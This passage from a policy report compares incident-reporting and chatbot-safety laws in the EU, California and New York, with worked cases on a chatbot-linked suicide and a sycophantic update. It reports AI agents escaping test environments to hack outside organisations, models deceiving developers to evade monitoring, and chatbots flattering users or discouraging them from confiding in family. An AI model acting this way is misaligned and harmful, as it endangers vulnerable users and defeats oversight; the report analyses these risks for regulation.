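Under *Article 55*, their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The Commission could not impose penalties until a year later, and models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to Stieffatre in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. GPT-4o was one of these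 older models, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT before the duty applied to it.

The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. Specific deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the AI Office published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it that summer, but Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still report incidents, but they have no fixed deadline.

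The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets these limits for the first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code specifies that harm to health may be mental as well as physical, so a report could cover a user who spends weeks in hospital with mania after a chatbot endorsed their delusions.

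The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the death. The company must report if it has established that the model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". A company could avoid reporting by not looking for such cases, so the Code also requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents.

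The first report gives the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, what the company has done or plans to do, and any action it recommends to the regulator. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, and the final report is due within 60 days of that point. By then the company should have analysed the root cause, including the model's outputs, the user's inputs and which safeguards failed. It must keep its records for at least five years.

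These requirements cover many of the incident-report fields that only a developer can fill in. They do not include exposure, so the AI Office could not calculate a failure rate from the reports alone. Near misses reach the Office only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. For example, the Code does not require a separate report if a classifier flags a suicidal user and nobody reads the flag, but the user survives unharmed.

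The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). It has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This addresses part of the companies' worry about liability, but it does not guarantee that courts cannot obtain the report.

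### California and New York: catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
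2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

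The developer must report to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

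New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act defines a reportable incident much as California's law does, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

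The table sets out the four regimes. The row on causation matters most for chatbots.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health; disrupted infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as California |
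| Causation | Established or reasonably likely; may be indirect | Established or suspected with reasonable likelihood; may be indirect | Harm must result from one of the listed events; deception counts without harm | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
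| Period starts when | The provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident | The developer learns of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office if one company made both model and system | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
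| Made public | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Annual anonymised summary from 2027; individual reports exempt from public-records law | Annual report by the new office |
| In effect | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025; penalties since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### One death under each regime

Suppose a 30-year-old man dies by suicide on 1 March 2027, after six weeks of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. His sister finds the conversations, in which the chatbot repeatedly talked him out of confiding in her. She writes to the developer's support address on 10 March, and a member of the safety team first reads her message on 24 March. The developer has signed the Code and released the model in 2026.

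If the man lived in the EU, Article 73 would not apply. The rules on high-risk systems would not take effect for another nine months, and they would not cover a general chatbot anyway.

Article 55 would apply, and the developer would have to report to the AI Office within ten days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. If the sister's message made the company aware, the report would be due on 20 March, four days before anyone on the safety team read the message. If the company became aware only when the safety team read it, the deadline would be 3 April. The Code does not settle which date counts. Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support staff showed that the difference matters in practice. A regulator that accepted the later date would reward a company for leaving its support messages unread.

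The developer then has to decide whether it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the death. The man's years of depression do not alone remove the duty, because the Code also covers indirect causes and despair can have more than one cause. But neither the Act nor the Code defines "reasonable likelihood". *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

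The interpretation of "reasonable likelihood" could greatly change the number of reports. Reporting every suicide among a billion users would mean almost 250 reports a day, most of them uninformative, while requiring proof of causation would produce almost none. Most single reports about chatbots would probably rate as "possible" on the WHO's scale for drug reactions. The developer would have to report this death if "possible" is enough, but not if "reasonable likelihood" means "probable".

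The lower threshold fits the purpose of the duty better because the AI Office, like drug regulators, needs to see a pattern before anyone can prove what caused it. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, which reduces the risk of too many reports. The Commission could settle the question by adding a worked example of a suicide to its guidance, much as Britain's MHRA did for therapy chatbots.

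The duty becomes harder to enforce if the man used another company's app built on the developer's model. The developer would still have the duty to report but might never hear of the death. The app's maker would have the conversations, but Article 55 would not require it to report unless it also counted as the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Code only requires the developer to tell app makers how to report.

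If the man lived in Los Angeles, the developer would not have to report his death under SB 53. Nobody stole the model, and it did not escape anyone's control or deceive its developer. Loss of control more naturally means that a developer can no longer direct or shut down its model, though a lawyer could argue that it also covers a chatbot that ignores its safety training. Even 51 similar suicides would not change the answer, because each would be a separate incident and the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single one. Conversation is also not among the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

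SB 53's 24-hour rule would not have helped before the death either, because it applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer whose classifier detects a user in immediate danger has no duty under this law to call anyone. For the same reason, the rule would not cover a warning like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case.

A death of this kind does not trigger New York's 72-hour deadline either, though that deadline is shorter than the EU's ten days. Lawmakers in California and New York chose to regulate catastrophic risk in these laws and left conversations with vulnerable users largely to separate laws on companion chatbots.

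### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual turnover. The July 2026 amendments also make the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office may inspect such a company's premises in the EU, order access to the system and require the company to keep data, which could include chat logs and records of flags, while officials investigate. The office can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, the offence closest to Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash reports.

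These powers are for supervising compliance with existing duties and do not create a new duty to report suicides. For a general chatbot, the reporting duty still comes from Article 55.

The first known use of the new powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cyberattacks. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, so it is disputed whether the reporting duty applied.

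Euronews reported in October 2026 that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Of these, monitoring is the most relevant to chatbots, because a company that does not look for users in crisis will seldom learn of an incident in time.

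On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, but might not decide until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A suicide linked to ChatGPT would not raise the dispute over research, because the model is already on the market. The regulator would instead have to show that the company should have suspected a causal link, which would require the conversation and the company's internal records.

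As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published any incident reports or counts under these laws. The EU's rules do not require the AI Office to publish them, so companies could be reporting deaths to it without the public knowing. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027 and will leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, public safety or cybersecurity. Even a complete summary could show no incidents in a year when many people died after talking to chatbots, because those deaths fall outside the law's definition of an incident.

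## Chatbot safety laws: California's SB 243 and Adam's Law

Two California laws deal with ordinary chatbot conversations that precede a single user's suicide, a case that the state's law on frontier models, SB 53, does not cover. SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, adds detailed duties towards users under 18. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027.

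Both laws apply to companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video-game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT has much broader uses than these exempt systems, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot. Trade groups objected to including general-purpose models, but legislative staff replied that people form intense attachments to those too, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

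### SB 243: a protocol and a count

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the company must publish its details. This duty protects users of every age. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

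From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must contain only the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the company's protocols.

The July 2025 draft would have required the company to report how often it detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. A later draft replaced both counts with the number of referrals, according to another California Legislature analysis. The count of times the chatbot brought up suicide was the closest to a count of failures. A referral is a safeguard at work, so the final law counts responses to distress but not the chatbot's mistakes.

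Suppose that two companies each have 10,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One company reports 9,000 referrals because its classifier catches 90% of these conversations, while the other reports 3,000 because its classifier catches 30%. The company with the better safeguard may look three times as dangerous. That company could report 45,000 referrals if it repeated the helpline number five times in each conversation it caught. False alarms would raise the count too, and readers cannot convert the count into a rate without the number of users or conversations. The law also does not specify whether companies should count referrals in California or worldwide.

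The count could still expose a gross failure. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so a service of that size that reported only a few thousand referrals a year would need to explain why. But a short fault would be hard to see in the count. If referrals stopped completely for five days, the length of time the sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use, the yearly total would fall by only 1.4%.

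Anyone who suffers an injury because a company violated SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But the law's main requirement is that companies maintain a protocol, so a family whose relative received a harmful reply would still have to show that the company broke the law, for example by having no working protocol.

Earlier drafts also required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary. Legislative staff defended the audits as a way to ensure companies "aren't grading their own homework". The industry group TechNet says lawmakers removed them after companies showed that they would be costly and could disclose proprietary information, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

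### From a vetoed bill to Adam's Law

Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that some parents and safety advocates had wanted a stricter bill than SB 243. That bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because it might have unintentionally banned minors from using chatbots altogether. Its sponsor, Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI, but the two halted it after other advocates criticised the measure and how it came about.

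Lawmakers built on that proposal in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the final version. The table sorts the duties in both laws by purpose.

| Purpose | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Crisis protocol for all users | Risk assessments, default limits and restrictions on what a chatbot writes to children |
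| Monitoring | No duty beyond counting referrals | Independent audits and channels for complaints |
| Reporting | Yearly count of crisis referrals, which the state publishes | Summaries of each audit for the attorney general and the public |
| Compensation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages for children harmed by certain violations |

### What companies must do for children

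The final text of Adam's Law, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), differs in many places from the drafts and from news summaries. It lists four covered harms that a child's use of a chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
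- illegal discrimination.

Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess these risks in writing and take reasonable measures against any it finds. The assessment must summarise the company's test results for each covered harm and explain its methods. A company that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. The law sets no pass mark and no minimum number of tests, so an assessment based on 100 conversations could comply, as could one based on 300,000.

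Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating in children, discouraging them from confiding in an adult, claiming to be conscious, or expressing romantic interest. This duty also covers "excessive praise or flattery", which was the fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Several of these behaviours resemble those that Microsoft's detectors look for, which suggests that companies could measure how often they occur.

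By default, a child's chatbot does not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. Each session is limited to one hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, though a company may let users aged 16 and 17 have memory if it adds effective safeguards. The chatbot may still remember information needed for the child's safety, so a warning from one conversation can carry over to the next. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, so the time limits would affect only the few heavy users.

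Under the final text's crisis rules, a company that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" must alert a linked parent (unless that would risk serious harm to the child), connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. It can therefore choose the crisis line and tell no parent, although CalMatters reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The June 2026 draft would have required an alert within 12 hours whenever there was a substantial risk of a covered harm. The final threshold resembles the one OpenAI used before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and it will tend to exclude early warnings for the same reason.

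If a company learns from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Keeping them would preserve evidence that families and investigators need, but both duties apply only if the company knows about the harm. No provision sets a minimum share of crises that its classifiers must detect.

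### Complaints, audits and lawsuits

Adam's Law requires each company to let third parties report incidents to it directly, and requires the attorney general to set up a public system for consumer complaints by 1 January 2028. A company does not have to forward the reports it receives or answer them within a set time. Someone in Allan Brooks's position would have a proper place to send a warning if it concerned a risk to a child, but could still get a useless reply. The June draft would also have let people read other reports made through a company's system, which could have helped parents notice that others had the same problem.

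Companies must complete their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later, and repeat it every two years. The auditor checks whether the company's policies and practices comply with the law and describes how the company tested its safeguards. Parental alerts failed in Common Sense Media's tests, and an audit could reveal that nobody at a company had checked whether they arrive. But the law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot or measure its failure rate.

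The audit section has two versions, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed that bill on 9 September, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The version that relies on the registry will therefore probably apply. Unlike the other version, it does not require the lead auditor to sign the report under penalty of perjury.

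Each company must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving its audit, and post a less detailed one on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Earlier drafts also required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits from 2028, but the current version does not. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Companion chatbots* (2026) had warned that this requirement would bring major annual costs. Without that report, the public will have to rely on the companies' own summaries, which may not be comparable.

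Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, can sue over violations of the crisis rules, the default limits, the restrictions on harmful content and some related safeguards. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Families cannot sue under this law merely because a company skipped its risk assessment or audit. The final text dropped the punitive damages included in earlier drafts.

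### One update under Adam's Law

Suppose that in March 2029 a large company wants to release a warmer version of its chatbot, trained partly on users' ratings. The company lets teenagers use the chatbot and passed its first audit the previous autumn.

1. The company decides whether the update is a substantial modification, meaning that it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI described its April 2025 update as "subtle changes", and a company that takes the same view here could skip the next three steps.
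2. If it is substantial, the company writes a risk assessment. It tests the new version with simulated teenagers and finds that the chatbot now praises extreme diets more often.
3. The company retrains the model or adds a filter, and documents what it did.
4. If the assessment shows an increased risk to children, an independent audit must take place before release. The law does not make clear whether this means the risk before or after the company's fixes. A company that wants to avoid a delay has a reason to choose the second reading, or to test less thoroughly.
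5. The company releases the update and corrects its public child safety policy if anything in it has changed.
6. A mother reports that the chatbot praised her daughter for skipping meals. The company receives the report through its own system, but has no duty to tell the state.
7. The company withdraws the update. Restoring the old version also changes how the chatbot works, so a cautious lawyer might ask for another risk assessment. The company could probably reuse the old one, since the law allows a single assessment for comparable chatbots.
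8. The attorney general may learn of the fault from a complaint, a news story or the next audit, which could be more than a year away. If 50,000 children in California were affected and the company was negligent, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $250 million.

Most of these duties apply before release. After release, the law relies mainly on complaints, periodic audits and the threat of penalties. A duty to report serious faults within days, like the EU's for general-purpose models, would shorten the wait in the last step.

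### Objections and replies

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that annual risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small firms. Lawmakers replaced the annual assessments with ones tied to new versions, and exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption addresses much of the objection, but revenue is a poor measure of exposure. A free app could have millions of teenage users and still be exempt because it earns very little.

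TechNet complained that the two laws overlap, with different rules on reminders, crisis protocols and sexual content. The final version of Adam's Law reduces the overlap by deleting SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The text does not appear to delay this deletion. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as California laws signed in 2026 normally do, the compulsory break reminders will lapse six months before their replacements start. Both laws still require a crisis protocol, but a company can write one that satisfies both. TechNet also pointed out that nobody yet knew whether SB 243 works. Companies will start reporting under SB 243 only on the day that most of Adam's Law takes effect. But waiting for those reports would have achieved little, because they will contain no failure rates.

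Age checks raise a privacy problem, since a company can protect children only if it knows which users are children. Adam's Law relies mainly on a signal from the user's device or app store, which gives one of four age brackets without identifying the person. Parents set the bracket on a child's device, so a teenager who borrows an adult's phone may pass as an adult. A company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections, but these include a two-hour daily limit that few adults would want. Requiring identity documents would be more accurate but much worse for privacy.

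The California Chamber of Commerce called the psychological harm standard nearly impossible to apply, because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. Courts often apply standards based on what is "reasonable", but they usually do so after the harm, while a company must decide before release. "Substantially modified" is similarly hard to apply in advance. A regulator could make it more precise with a fixed test, such as whether an update raises the rate of any restricted behaviour by more than a set amount. The company would then have to run that test on every update, including subtle ones.

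Free speech could become the most serious legal obstacle. The American Innovators Network warned that a ban on excessive sycophancy might violate the First Amendment. Committee staff believe the state can restrict AI operating on its own, and cite a Florida judge who rejected a free speech defence by the chatbot company Character.AI. That case has since settled, leaving the broader question open.

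Other critics thought the bill too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute and a teachers' union wanted an explicit ban on simulated affection or friendship with children. The final law goes much of the way, banning chatbots from expressing romantic interest, claiming to feel emotion or encouraging reliance on them for emotional support. But it dropped several provisions that advocates had reason to value. One draft required companies to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor, and another gave researchers access to anonymised audit data.

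### Adults in crisis

Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked lawmakers to extend Adam's Law to users of all ages, but they did not. The bill would not have covered Allan Brooks or Sophie Rottenberg, who were both adults. SB 243's crisis protocol does cover adults, but it might have helped little in either case. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Rottenberg, and Brooks's delusions were not about suicide or self-harm, the only crises the protocol has to address.

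In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for protections that would also cover adults. They wanted proven procedures for recalling a chatbot, public logs of incidents, and direct notice to users who had received harmful sycophantic or delusional replies. Adam's Law requires none of these, even for children. Notifying users would be fairly easy after a fault like the one in April 2025, because the company knows which accounts used the faulty version.

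### New York, Australia and the UK

New York's law on chatbots and children, from October 2026, takes a more direct approach to prevention. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the New York bill built on the language of California's vetoed AB 1064, and California advocates cited it as a model for banning simulated intimacy. Such a ban is easier to understand than a risk assessment, but because chatbots fail at random, a regulator still has to decide how many forbidden replies a company's chatbot may produce before the company has broken the law.

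Australia's digital duty of care, the subject of legislation in November 2026, also aims mainly at prevention. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm but lets the company choose them. It resembles the general duty that California's lawmakers considered and dropped. Such a duty can cover dangers the law doesn't list, such as delusions, and can protect adults as well as minors. But companies get less guidance, and may learn what counts as reasonable only when a regulator or court rules against them.

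The UK is debating whether chatbots should have to pass safety tests before release, as many physical products do. Testing could catch common failures, such as a chatbot that endorses most of a user's delusions. It is much less suited to rare failures, because showing that a failure is rare takes many tests in which it doesn't occur. A British rule would also need its own definition of a substantial modification, or a company could pass the test and then release a very different version without testing it again.
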